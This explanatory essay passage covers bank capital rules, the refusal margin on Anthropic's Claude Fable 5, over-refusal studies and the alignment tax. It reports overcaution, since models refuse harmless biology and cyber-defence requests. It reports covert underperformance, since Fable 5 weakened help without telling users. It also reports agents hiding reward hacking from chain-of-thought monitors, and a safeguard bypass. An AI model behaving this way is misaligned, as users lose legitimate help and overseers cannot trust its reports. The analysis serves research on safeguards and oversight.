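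Barr's successor, Michelle Bowman, presented a very different package on 19 March 2026. Staff estimated that the package, together with planned changes to the annual stress tests, would cut core capital requirements for the largest banks by 4.8 per cent, according to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Open Board Meeting* (2026). A bank that now needs 11 per cent would need about 10.5. With an earlier revision of a simpler limit on borrowing included, the cut in Tier 1 requirements across the banking system would be $117 billion, a little under 6 per cent of the capital banks have. The board voted 6–1 to seek comments, with Barr against, according to National Mortgage News' *Basel, G-SIB proposals lower bank capital across the board*.

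Bowman argued that excessive requirements on low-risk business had driven mortgage lending to companies outside the banking system, where regulators have less control. If so, part of the margin has moved the risk instead of reducing it. Her colleague Christopher Waller pointed out that the old rules counted trading risks in both the capital formula and the stress test. He also objected to fixed dollar thresholds, which become stricter as banks grow along with the economy, even if no bank becomes more dangerous. This is regulatory ratcheting that no one has decided on. A regulator could correct these specific faults without reducing capital overall.

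Barr agreed with some of the corrections but called the overall reductions "unnecessary and unwise". He counted more than 20 places where the package was materially weaker than the international standard. His best example concerns short-term borrowing from financial markets, which is the kind of funding Northern Rock lost. When the Federal Reserve designed the extra capital charge for the largest banks, it meant this borrowing to account for 20 per cent of a bank's risk score. The actual share was about 30 per cent, because the banks relied on such borrowing more than expected. The proposal would bring the share back to 20 per cent by giving the borrowing less weight. The staff replied that the borrowing has been stable as a share of the banks' total assets. But a danger larger than the regulator assumed is normally a reason for more protection. The staff also said their analysis had not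 covered whether this funding had become more likely to vanish in a panic, when asked about it.

The staff also argued that capital would stay within the range of best levels estimated in published research. This is weak reassurance because the range in the table is so wide. Their better point was that requirements would remain at least as strict as just before the pandemic. Banks came through the pandemic well at that level, but it was not a full test because governments were supporting their borrowers on an enormous scale.

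The Federal Reserve (2026) finalized its changes to the stress test on 30 September. On 1 December Bowman told Congress that she expected a vote on the capital rules by the end of the month (Schroeder, 2026, *Bowman: Fed set to finalize ‘Basel’ bank capital rules by end of year*).

Barr and Bowman both support one change that would make the rules stricter. The new rules would make banks with at least $100 billion in assets deduct from their capital any losses on bonds they might sell. At the end of 2022, Silicon Valley Bank reported core capital of about 12 per cent, far above its requirement. But rising interest rates had cut the market value of its bonds, and it had about $15 billion of unrecorded losses on those it planned to keep until they matured, nearly as much as its entire capital. It collapsed in March 2023, when depositors noticed the losses. Banks would still not have to deduct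 losses on bonds they plan to keep, which made up most of Silicon Valley Bank's bond losses.

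## AI refusals: the wide safety margin on Claude Fable 5

A company that offers an AI model to the public has to set its safety margin request by request, because the same question about a virus may come from a student or from someone who wants to build a weapon. In June 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5 with a very wide margin. It passed almost every biology question, including questions about hay fever, to a weaker model.

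An AI system over-refuses when it should answer a request but instead refuses it or diverts it to a weaker model. Over-refusal is a false positive, like a scanner stopping a harmless parcel. Companies can't avoid it entirely without letting some dangerous requests through, so the dispute is about how much of it to accept.

### How a classifier creates a margin

Safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests or outputs and block those they score as dangerous, do much of the blocking. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company makes one. Staff write rules about what to block and what to allow, produce training examples that follow them, and train the classifier on those examples. The classifier can then score requests it has never seen. If a score is above a threshold set by the company, the main model doesn't answer.

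Classifiers need a margin because they misjudge some requests and some users disguise what they want. Anthropic therefore sets the threshold low enough to catch requests that are probably harmless. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) calls these requests the "safety margin" and explains that a request has to look very clearly safe to get through.

The margin also limits the damage when someone gets past the classifier. According to Anthropic, most such breaches are small and reach only requests near the boundary. If those requests are harmless, the breach does little damage.

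### Where to set the threshold

Suppose that a request has a probability *p* of being harmful. Blocking a harmless request costs *B*, and serving a harmful one causes a loss of *L*. If the company serves the request, the expected loss is *pL*. If it blocks the request, it loses *B* only when the request was harmless, so the expected loss is (1 − *p*)*B*. It should block when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*B*, which is the same as

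*p* > *B*/(*B* + *L*)

If blocking a harmless request is as bad as serving a harmful one, the company should block any request that is more likely than not to be harmful. If serving a harmful request is 99 times worse, it should block any request with more than a 1 per cent chance of being harmful. The best pass mark for a drug trial depended on a similar ratio.

Both harms depend on what the person could get without the stronger model. A user whose question goes to a weaker model loses only the difference between the two answers, which may be nothing for a simple question. An attacker who gets an answer gains only what he could not have learned from the weaker model, a textbook or a search engine, so *L* can be small even when the question sounds alarming.

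These numbers are invented for illustration. A model receives 100 million biology requests in a month, and 100 of them come from people who would use the answer to do harm. A wrongful block costs the user $1. Each harmful answer has a 1-in-10,000 chance of contributing to a $100 billion disaster, so the expected loss from a harmful answer, *L*, is $10 million and the threshold is about 1 in 10 million.

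| How the request looks | Requests | Harmful ones | Chance of harm | Loss if all served | Loss if all blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly harmless | 90 million | 1 | 1 in 90 million | $10 million | $90 million |
| Probably harmless | 9 million | 9 | 1 in 1 million | $90 million | $9 million |
| Ambiguous | 900,000 | 30 | 1 in 30,000 | $300 million | $0.9 million |
| Suspicious | 100,000 | 60 | 1 in 1,700 | $600 million | $0.1 million |

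The company should serve the first group and block the other three. It then blocks 10 million requests to stop 99 harmful ones, or about 100,000 harmless requests for each harmful one. Nearly every blocked user will be innocent and will think the system is broken, even though it is working as well as it can given these numbers.

The result depends heavily on *L*, though. If a harmful answer cost $100,000 on average instead of $10 million, the company should serve the probably harmless group as well, and 9 million of the 10 million blocks would be mistakes. Bank regulators have at least a few crises to study, but nobody has records to estimate *L* from for an AI-assisted biological attack.

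The formula also treats *p* as fixed, but people with bad intentions can adapt. Once they know that one kind of request gets through, more of them will disguise their requests as that kind, which raises its chance of harm. This is a reason to set the threshold somewhat lower than one based on last month's data.

### The launch in June 2026

In April, Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model only to a limited group of cyber defenders and makers of critical software, because it considered the model's hacking abilities too dangerous for general release. On 9 June it released two versions of a successor. Mythos 5 went to a small group of trusted organizations. Fable 5, the same underlying model with stronger safeguards, went to everyone.

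Fable 5's classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers. In Anthropic's own apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the blocked requests, and the user saw a notice. At launch Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions and that the safeguards were "still stricter than would be ideal".

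Earlier Claude models blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. Anthropic said it no longer trusted that approach because it was worried about well-resourced groups doing risky biological research, and because its models had become much better at practical science. In one test, models of this class outperformed specialized software at predicting how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy. The skill is useful for treating disease, but someone could also use it to design a dangerous virus.

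Dangerous and beneficial biology are often hard to tell apart. Scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the germ it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on the toxic parts of snake venom. Anthropic wrote in August that it had therefore deliberately blocked almost all biology at launch, knowing this would frustrate legitimate users. Refining the classifier first would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months.

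There is a good case that releasing Fable 5 with a wide margin was better than delaying it. People with biology questions would have had to use Opus 4.8 either way, and programmers and lawyers got a better model sooner. But that comparison doesn't show that a narrower filter in June would have been too dangerous, and Anthropic had a commercial interest in releasing early. The case also gets weaker every week the margin stays in place, because the company could have used that time to finish the classifier.

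Users soon found odd refusals. AIChief, summarizing a report by The Verge, wrote that Fable 5 would not discuss subjects including hay fever, how asthma medicine works and how antibiotic resistance develops, though it did answer "what is DNA". Opus 4.8 usually gave a correct answer instead. The formula gives no reason to block a question about hay fever by itself, since the answer helps no attacker. Anthropic blocked it because the classifier could not yet reliably separate such questions from riskier ones.

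*Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*, published by the trade publication pharmaphorum, reported that the rerouting of scientific and security questions had provoked a backlash among AI researchers. Most of the anger seems to have been about a separate limit on help with advanced AI development. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that critics focused on a passage in the model's documentation, which disclosed that Fable 5 would deliberately give weaker help with such work without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. Within a day it apologized and promised to make the limit visible.

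The critics were right that hiding a block makes each false positive more harmful, and this applies to any safety margin. A user who unknowingly gets a worse answer may rely on it, whereas a notice would let them rephrase the question or look elsewhere. Criticism of the visible safeguards was milder. Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, called them "a little too trigger-happy" and hoped the company would adjust them over time.

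Refusals lowered Fable 5's score far more on one science test than overall, according to Vals AI, an outside company that tests models on economically useful tasks. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that the overall score was 75.14 per cent when Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 refused, and 74.92 per cent when every refusal counted as a failure. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the same change in counting cut the score from 93 to 56 per cent and the model's rank from 2nd to 94th.

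So the average user was barely affected, but a scientist who needed Fable 5 itself lost a great deal. The total science score dropped by 38 percentage points, so Opus 4.8, the substitute, must have answered that share of the questions correctly. At least on exam questions, diverting users to Opus 4.8 did far less harm than refusing to answer. The weaker model is more likely to fall short on long research projects, which are harder.

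### The government's order

The US government learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way round some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Three days after the launch, it applied export controls to both models, which barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone.

Anthropic says the breach was minor. The company tested several weaker models, including some from competitors, and found that they could produce the same results. If that is right, serving those requests added almost no harm, and the marginal test gave little reason to block them. Anthropic is an interested party, but it says it reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon.

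Anthropic still trained a stricter classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

This part of the margin seems to have added very little safety. It probably did help end a suspension that had blocked all users' requests for nearly three weeks, and it was a small burden by comparison. Anthropic settled the matter by adding protection, much as nuclear operators add equipment rather than argue with an inspector, and its users got more false positives as a result.

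The trouble arose partly because there was no agreed way to judge how serious a breach was. Anthropic has since been drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. One of its four criteria is how much more a breach lets someone do than existing tools, including weaker models, allow. This is roughly *L* in the formula. With an agreed way of estimating it, the government could have judged whether the June breach justified a suspension.

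### What the August update changed

On 7 August Anthropic announced that it had cut biology-related diversions by about 85 per cent across its products. It had rewritten the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier. Fable 5 would now usually answer questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5.

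One way a company can reduce false positives is to move the threshold. In the invented example, it would then serve every request in the probably harmless group. Wrongful blocks would fall by 90 per cent, saving users $9 million, but nine more harmful requests would get through, at an expected cost of $90 million.

The company could also train a better classifier. Suppose the new one recognizes that 8 million of those 9 million requests are about hay fever and homework, and that all nine harmful requests are among the remaining million. If the company serves the 8 million and blocks the rest, wrongful blocks fall by 80 per cent and no additional harmful request gets through. Unlike moving a threshold, which trades one kind of error for the other, a better classifier can reduce one without increasing the other.

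The August update probably relied mostly on a better classifier rather than a looser threshold. Anthropic says the classifier had become better at telling harmless questions from dual-use ones, and that it had checked that the new version would still generally block harmful and dual-use questions. But the 85 per cent fall cannot confirm this, because moving the threshold alone could have produced it. An outsider would need to know what share of harmful test requests each version missed, which Anthropic did not disclose. It may have good reason not to, since attackers would also read the figure, but an independent evaluator could check it in confidence.

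Anthropic also later described the figure more narrowly. In August the 85 per cent referred to biology-related diversions in general, but *Made with Fable 5.1* applies it to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. The two descriptions agree only if nearly all the diverted requests were of that kind, which is possible given how broad the first classifier was.

If the new classifier does catch about as much as the old one, most of the original margin added no protection, and keeping it would have been clearly excessive. That doesn't make the launch decision a mistake, because Anthropic did not have the better classifier in June. American nuclear requirements tended to stay in force once written. Anthropic, by contrast, had a strong reason to reduce its margin, because users could complain to it directly and it lost business when the model was less useful.

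### The September report and Fable 5.1

In September Anthropic published a 154-page report on the misuse of its models. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* describes five cases in which researchers used Claude for advanced biology that could also help someone make a weapon. One asked for help with a grant proposal to make the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus more transmissible and more dangerous. Anthropic blocked the request. It banned the accounts in all five cases and told the authorities, but did not allege that any researcher meant harm.

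The cases are evidence that people do make worrying requests and can plausibly say they are doing ordinary science. They are weaker evidence for the wide margin, because a proposal to make a virus more dangerous is very different from a question about asthma, and a much narrower classifier ought to catch the proposal. The report, as Fox Business describes it, also does not connect the cases to Fable 5 in particular.

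Anthropic had released Fable 5.1 by early October. Users of its programming tool could expect about 60 per cent fewer interruptions from the cyber safeguards, partly because Anthropic now allows the model to look for flaws in software, though still not to write programs that exploit them. This is a third way to reduce blocks, in which the company decides to serve requests it would once have counted as correctly blocked. The change is consistent with Anthropic's finding in June that weaker models could find the same flaws.

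Anthropic says in Fable 5.1's system card, which describes its safety tests, that it chose a wider margin because the model is more capable at hacking. Fable 5.1's classifiers trigger less often than Fable 5's did at launch but more often than Opus 5's. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic expected Opus 5's classifiers to intervene about 85 per cent less than Fable 5's, a figure unrelated to the biology update. This pattern matches the formula. A less capable model can do less additional harm, so *L* is smaller and the threshold should be higher.

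### Access for verified professionals

Some requests will remain ambiguous however good classifiers become, because a defender testing a network and a criminal attacking it may type the same words. AI companies have therefore begun to check the identity and work of certain users and to give them models that block fewer requests.

Anthropic runs two such schemes, the Life Sciences Verification Program and the Cyber Verification Program. Its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three levels of access for security professionals on 6 October, and acknowledged that the safeguards on Anthropic's general models "block most cyber work". OpenAI offers a less restricted service to selected research institutions. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* likewise concedes that OpenAI's standard safeguards can cause researchers "high friction".

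Verifying that a user is a scientist lowers the chance of harm and raises the cost of a wrongful block. An ambiguous request from the table has a 1-in-30,000 chance of harm. If harmful users are 100 times rarer among verified scientists, the chance falls to 1 in 3 million. That is still above the threshold of 1 in 10 million, so the company should block the request. But a good answer is worth much more to a scientist designing a drug than to a curious member of the public. If a wrongful block costs the scientist $100 instead of $1, the threshold rises to about 1 in 100,000, and the company should serve the request.

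Blocking such people could forfeit a large benefit. Anthropic said in June that Mythos 5 had helped its own protein designers do parts of their work about ten times faster. Most outside scientists could not use the model this way. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* confirmed that the company's most capable model was still blocking research tasks in the life sciences, and called access for scientists one of the company's highest priorities. It also said that many delays in drug development come from policy and operations, so making one early stage ten times faster speeds up the development of a new medicine by much less.

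The case that the margin was excessive is strongest for these professionals. At launch, Anthropic expected some biomedical researchers to get access within weeks. Two months later, it still described Fable 5 as unusable for professional biology research. It did not report enrolling its first participants until it released Fable 5.1. The August update did little for these professionals because it was mainly meant for people with everyday questions.

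Verification produces its own false positives, because a large drug company can document its security and purpose more easily than a student or an independent researcher can. When Mythos 5.1 appeared, only certain American organizations could use it. Verification also produces false negatives, since a vetted employee may be malicious or lose control of an account, and whoever is using the account then has a less restricted model than the public does.

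The latest versions keep this arrangement. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a single model released on 9 November, as Fable with strong safeguards for the public and as Mythos with fewer for verified organizations. On one test of scientific research, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports scores of 74.6 per cent for Fable and 75.3 for Mythos, and attributes the gap to tasks where the safeguards intervened. The wide margin now lowers the score very little on that test, though a general science test may contain few of the virology and toxicology tasks that Fable still diverts.

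### What refusal rates can show

Researchers were measuring over-refusal well before Fable 5. XSTest, from 2023, asked models harmless questions that sounded dangerous, such as how to kill (stop) a Python process. OR-Bench followed in 2024 with a much larger collection. Many of these questions were artificial, and newer models handle them easily.

In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) tested three models on 2,390 requests from an American contest in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request came from a legitimate defender, so every refusal was a false positive in the sense that the user meant no harm. The models refused 12.2 per cent of the requests overall. The refusal rate was 19.5 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 10.2 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 6.6 per cent for Meta's Llama 3.3.

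The models refused most often where the students most needed help. They refused 43.8 per cent of requests about hardening a system against attack and 34.3 per cent of those about analysing malicious software, but none about reading activity logs. They refused 30.5 per cent of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2 per cent of the others. However, the overall meaning of a request predicted refusals better than these words did. When Campbell and colleagues used meaning to predict refusals, their method ranked a refused request above an answered one 83 per cent of the time. When they used only the attack words and claims of authorization, the figure was 57 per cent, slightly above the 50 per cent expected by chance.

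The models refused 21.8 per cent of requests in which students said they were authorized defenders, but only 13.7 per cent of the same requests after the researchers removed the claim. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to associate such claims with attackers who lie. Anyone can type such a claim, so it's sensible to give it little weight. But it should count against a user only if attackers make it more often than defenders do, and in this contest nobody making it was an attacker. A company can verify its users instead of guessing whether they are telling the truth.

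The study has limits. All three models date from 2024, and the researchers found refusals by searching for typical phrases. They also counted vague answers as refusals, which may have raised the refusal rates somewhat. They worry most about automated defence systems, which may be unable to rephrase a refused request and could leave a computer exposed without alerting anyone. This is plausible, but the study tested only single requests and no automated systems.

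Even a perfect count of refusals would not show that the models were too cautious, because no attackers asked for help in the contest and we can't tell how many the models would have stopped. If attackers send the same requests as defenders, a model that refused none of the students would also refuse none of the attackers. Campbell and colleagues reply that attackers can use models with no safeguards, so the safeguards mainly burden defenders. This argument is strong for tasks that unrestricted models do well, but much weaker for a model that can do things no unrestricted model can, which was Anthropic's reason for the safeguards on Fable 5.

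A refusal rate also depends on what people ask. The Batch and Anthropic give very different rates for Fable 5 in the days around its launch.

| Where the requests came from | Share that Fable 5 refused or diverted |
|---|---|
| Ordinary use, by session | Under 5% |
| Artificial Analysis, a general set of useful tasks | About 8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions | 9% |
| Agents' Last Exam, a set of long tasks | About 35% |
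| Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% |

All five describe the same model and classifiers. A company could cite the first to make its safeguards look light, and a critic could cite the last to make them look absurd.

Comparisons between models have the same weakness, even when every model gets the same questions. RefusalBench, one of the newer benchmarks along with BioTIER, found refusal rates from 0.1 to 94.6 per cent among 19 models. With a range that wide, it is very unlikely that all 19 have the right margin for the same risk, but the rates do not show which are wrong. The model at 0.1 per cent may be giving dangerous help, or it may be too weak for its help to matter. The model at 94.6 per cent may be useless to biologists, or its maker may be blocking a whole subject for two months while it trains a better classifier.

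To tell these apart, a tester has to give each model both harmful and harmless requests and report the error rate for each kind. Someone then has to estimate how common harmful requests are in real use, and how much the answers would add to what an attacker could already do. Anthropic can make the first estimate better than any outsider because it sees the traffic. The second estimate requires experts who can test the model without its safeguards, and they have to repeat it whenever a weaker or freely available model catches up.

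## The alignment tax: what making AI safer costs in ability, speed and money

The classifiers on Fable 5 are separate from the model, so Anthropic could narrow them without changing the model. Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests and behave as people want, which is called alignment. This training changes the model that everyone uses, and can leave it worse at mathematics or translation. The alignment tax is any ability, money or time a developer gives up to make an AI system safe.

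Wiktionary's entry for *alignment tax* traces the term to a talk that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave in San Francisco in August 2019. Christiano credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher whose main concern was delay. Yudkowsky's *aligning adds time* (2017) proposes that a careful project to build advanced AI would take at least 50 per cent longer than one that cut every corner, or two years longer, whichever is less. If the reckless project took two years, the careful one would need at least three. Yudkowsky offered this as a conjecture for readers to vote on.

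Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, described three parts of the tax in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022). A performance tax is lost ability. A development tax is the researchers' time, computing and pay for people who rate answers that the work requires. A time-to-deployment tax is the time it takes to make a trained model safe enough to release. Safeguards that run whenever someone uses the model also require more computing.

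A safety method that costs little money can still delay a system's release. AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* judges that training AI systems to have human values would cost little and reduce performance only slightly, but would probably take longer to get right than other approaches. Delay is also harder to measure than expense or lost performance. OpenAI said it spent six months making GPT-4 safer and more aligned before its release in March 2023, but it would have needed some of that time to prepare the product anyway.

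### How safety training damages other skills

A language model's skills all depend on the same large set of numbers, called weights. Each step of training adjusts the weights slightly to make a desired answer more likely. If that answer is a refusal, nothing in the calculation prevents changes to weights that the model also uses for arithmetic.

In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described how they had trained GPT-3 to follow instructions, using the judgements of about 40 contractors. The resulting model, InstructGPT, was a forerunner of ChatGPT. The training made it worse at several academic tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. The researchers reduced these losses by mixing in some of GPT-3's original training, in which the model predicts ordinary text, so that each adjustment also helped preserve the old skills. This raised the score on one test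 above GPT-3's, but reading comprehension and translation still lagged. All the training added to GPT-3 used less than 2 per cent as much computing as GPT-3's original training.

Other researchers found similar losses. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) credits Lin and colleagues with the first comprehensive study of the tax. Of the remedies the team tried, a simple average of the model's weights from before and after alignment worked best.

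The largest recent losses come from reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a reasoning model with 32 billion weights on 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe answers. They tried two sets of examples. The answers in SafeChain come with long reasoning, while those in DirectRefusal are simple refusals after a short, fixed piece of reasoning. The table gives percentages.

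| Version of the model | Competition maths | Graduate-level science | Other maths problems | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| Then trained on SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |
| Or trained on DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |

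DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it left the model less accurate than before it learned to reason. It looks even worse on the marginal test. SafeChain prevented about 30 harmful answers per hundred dangerous questions and lowered accuracy by 7 points. DirectRefusal prevented another 30 but lowered accuracy by a further 24 points, more than three times the loss for the same improvement.

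Whether those last 30 were worth preventing depends on what they were. One of Huang and colleagues' example questions asks for "the f word" in Spanish. Refusing to translate a swear word is very different from refusing to help with a weapon, but a simple count of harmful answers gives them equal weight.

The experiment probably also overstates the tax a competent developer would face. The DirectRefusal training took ten minutes on eight chips, so its development tax was close to zero. It included no mathematics, although OpenAI had shown three years earlier that mixing in other material helps. Because every example had the same short reasoning, the training may also have taught the model to end its reasoning early, as well as to refuse.

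When Huang and colleagues trained a DeepSeek model on SafeChain, it lost only 1 point on the science test, but harmful answers also fell less, from 50.7 to 42.1 per cent. SafeChain's examples came from a related DeepSeek model, so the researchers suspected that training does less damage when the examples resemble what the model would have written itself. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested this by rewriting safety examples in the style of the model being trained. With the DirectRefusal examples, average reasoning accuracy was 30.2 per cent higher than after ordinary training, and safety was maintained. Models lost more reasoning ability when the examples were further from their own style.

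The same alignment method can also reduce one model's abilities far more than another's. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) describes an adjustable add-on that strengthens alignment. Turning it up lowered the score of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B on school mathematics from 82.2 to 65.5 per cent, but lowered that of Meta's Llama 3.1-8B by only 2.3 points. Llama's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat popular falsehoods, nevertheless rose by more than Qwen's.

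### Confining the changes

In *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) looked for changes to a model's weights that don't affect other tasks. Suppose one small part of a model multiplies two inputs by weights of 2 and 3, then adds the results. If mathematics questions always produce the inputs 1 and 1, the output is 5. Safety training can then add 0.5 to the first weight and subtract 0.5 from the second without changing this output. But a harmful request that produces the inputs 1 and 0 will now give 2.5 instead of 2, so the model can learn to treat it differently.

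In general, let *W* be a table of weights and *K* the inputs that ordinary tasks produce. A change Δ is harmless to those tasks if Δ*K* = 0, because then

(*W* + Δ)*K* = *WK*

Niu and colleagues calculated *K* from 1,000 questions on common sense, mathematics and programming. At each step of safety training, they removed the part of the adjustment that would have changed how the model handled those questions. Ordinary tasks use nearly every direction at least a little, so they treated the least-used directions as unused.

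They compared their method, NSPO, with several others on Qwen2.5-7B. The first two columns of figures show the percentage of requests the model complied with in each of two collections of harmful requests, and the last two show the percentage of mathematics problems it answered correctly.

| Training | Harmful: HarmBench | Harmful: SORRY-Bench | School maths | Harder maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
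| None added | 13.8 | 41.9 | 81.7 | 74.8 |
| SafeRLHF | 32.3 | 38.0 | 75.3 | 44.6 |
| W-DOOR | 0.5 | 15.0 | 57.9 | 37.2 |
| BFPO | 11.3 | 34.3 | 83.9 | 74.6 |
| NSPO | 0.5 | 19.5 | 82.0 | 75.1 |

W-DOOR and NSPO are equally safe on HarmBench, but W-DOOR halves the model's ability in harder mathematics, while NSPO does not reduce it. W-DOOR is somewhat safer on the other collection, so a developer who cared only about refusals might still prefer it. For most purposes, though, nearly all of its alignment tax is unnecessary.

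NSPO did not remove the tax everywhere. On Llama 3-8B, the share of its answers that judges preferred on an instruction-following test fell by about 3 points. Using a larger sample of ordinary tasks protected ability better but left less room to improve safety. Both models were small and had already received some safety training from their makers, so the results cover only the last increment of safety. None of the seven ability tests consists of harmless questions that sound dangerous, so a model could keep its scores while wrongly refusing many such questions.

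Similar methods have followed. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) recalculates the protected directions at intervals, because they can shift as training changes the model.

### The tax as an angle

*What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) offers a theory of why the alignment tax varies so much. A model turns each piece of text into a list of thousands of numbers, which is a point in a space with that many dimensions. Young assumes that moving the point in one direction makes the model's behaviour safer, and that moving it in another makes the model better at some skill. The tax then depends on the angle *α* between the two directions.

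Suppose training may move the point by a distance of at most *B*. If the skill changes by *C*, the greatest possible gain in safety is

*S* = *C* cos *α* + sin *α* √(*B*² − *C*²)

When *α* is 90 degrees, the developer can get the full safety gain, *B*, without affecting skill. When *α* is 120 degrees, the full gain reduces skill by half of *B*. A developer who wants to keep skill unchanged at that angle can get only *B* sin *α*, or 87 per cent of the full gain. Giving up the last 13 per cent of the gain therefore avoids the whole loss of skill, which is the kind of trade-off Niu and colleagues were looking for.

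Young defines the "tax rate" as the square of cos *α*, which is 0.25 at both 120 and 60 degrees, although the formula shows that safety training improves the skill at 60 degrees. The rate measures how closely safety and a skill are entangled, but not whether the entanglement hurts or helps. Young describes a rate of 1 as meaning that any gain in safety requires a loss of ability, which is right only when the two directions are opposed.

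The theory also predicts that the tax on unrelated skills shrinks as models grow, because unrelated directions are closer to right angles in a space with more dimensions. With 40 unrelated skills, the combined tax rate would be about 10 per cent in 400 dimensions and 1 per cent in 4,000. But an overlap that comes from the subject itself, as it probably does between dangerous and beneficial biology, would remain however large the model became.

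Young has not measured any of these angles, and says earlier findings fit the theory but don't confirm it, because many other theories would fit them too. The theory also describes a single round of training, but developers and their customers often train a model further. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) derives conditions under which later training on harmless tasks makes a model less safe. Under those conditions, the damage grows with the fourth power of training time, so doubling the training time multiplies the damage by sixteen. A developer would have to test the model again after each change, and perhaps repeat the safety training.

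### What safeguards cost to run

A company pays to train a model once, but a classifier uses computing power on every request. In January 2025 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic reported that their classifiers cut the success rate of attempts to get round a model's safeguards from 86 to 4.4 per cent. The classifiers also added 23.7 per cent to the computing needed to run the model. A company that spends $1 billion a year running its models would pay $237 million more.

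A year later Anthropic described a successor that adds only about 1 per cent to costs, or $10 million for the same company. A check that uses very little computing power monitors the model's internal activity during every exchange and passes only suspicious exchanges to a full classifier. As with the biology classifier, better engineering removed most of the original 23.7 per cent cost.

Developers can also watch for misbehaviour by reading the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Keeping that reasoning readable may mean accepting a less capable model, a trade-off that OpenAI researchers call a monitorability tax. *CoT Monitoring* (2025), an earlier paper, used the term more narrowly, for the improvement a developer forgoes by not training hard on the reasoning itself. It reports that agents (models that carry out tasks) became both more capable and better behaved when training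 lightly penalized signs of cheating in their reasoning. With heavier penalties, they kept cheating but stopped mentioning it.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes a second form of alignment tax. A small model that reasons for a long time can be almost as capable as a large model that reasons briefly, and its reasoning reveals more about what it is doing. A company that chose the small model would spend more on computing and lose a little ability. OpenAI found that reading the reasoning worked much better than watching only actions and answers, so the tax could be worthwhile where misbehaviour would be serious.

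The size of this tax is uncertain because OpenAI trained each model only once, tested ability only in mathematics, science and programming, and did not count the extra time users would spend waiting. OpenAI also found a way to reduce the tax. Asking a model follow-up questions about a finished task, and reading the new reasoning, made its behaviour easier to detect. A company could limit these questions to cases where something looked wrong.

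### When alignment made models more useful

Anthropic researchers Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) found in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* that the size of the alignment tax depended on the model. They placed a 4,600-word text before each request, made up of 14 invented conversations in which an assistant was polite, helpful and accurate. Small models wrote worse computer programs with this text, probably because it confused them, while the two largest, with 13 billion and 52 billion weights, wrote better ones. On a test of predicting the last word of a passage, models of all sizes did slightly worse with the text.

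Showing a model some polite conversations leaves its weights unchanged, and Askell and colleagues warned that stronger methods might carry a larger alignment tax. InstructGPT's training did change the weights, but users gained far more than the academic tests suggested they had lost. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. On tasks that called for answers based only on a supplied text, InstructGPT invented facts 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3.

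If customers prefer the aligned model, the tax is negative and a developer will pay for alignment without encouragement. However, InstructGPT's users liked it mostly for following instructions. A company has much less commercial reason to teach a model to refuse a would-be poisoner, since the refusal protects someone who is not a customer. So although InstructGPT is good evidence that alignment in the broad sense can be profitable, it is weak evidence that protection against misuse will be.

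### Whether the tax buys safety

The same distinction matters when developers report progress on safety. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues asked whether safety tests measure anything that ability tests do not. They combined several ability tests into one score and compared it with the results of safety tests across dozens of models. Scores on TruthfulQA and on a test of moral judgement each had a correlation of about 0.8 with general ability. A developer could therefore improve its results on these tests by training a larger model, without doing any safety work, and report the improvement as progress on safety.

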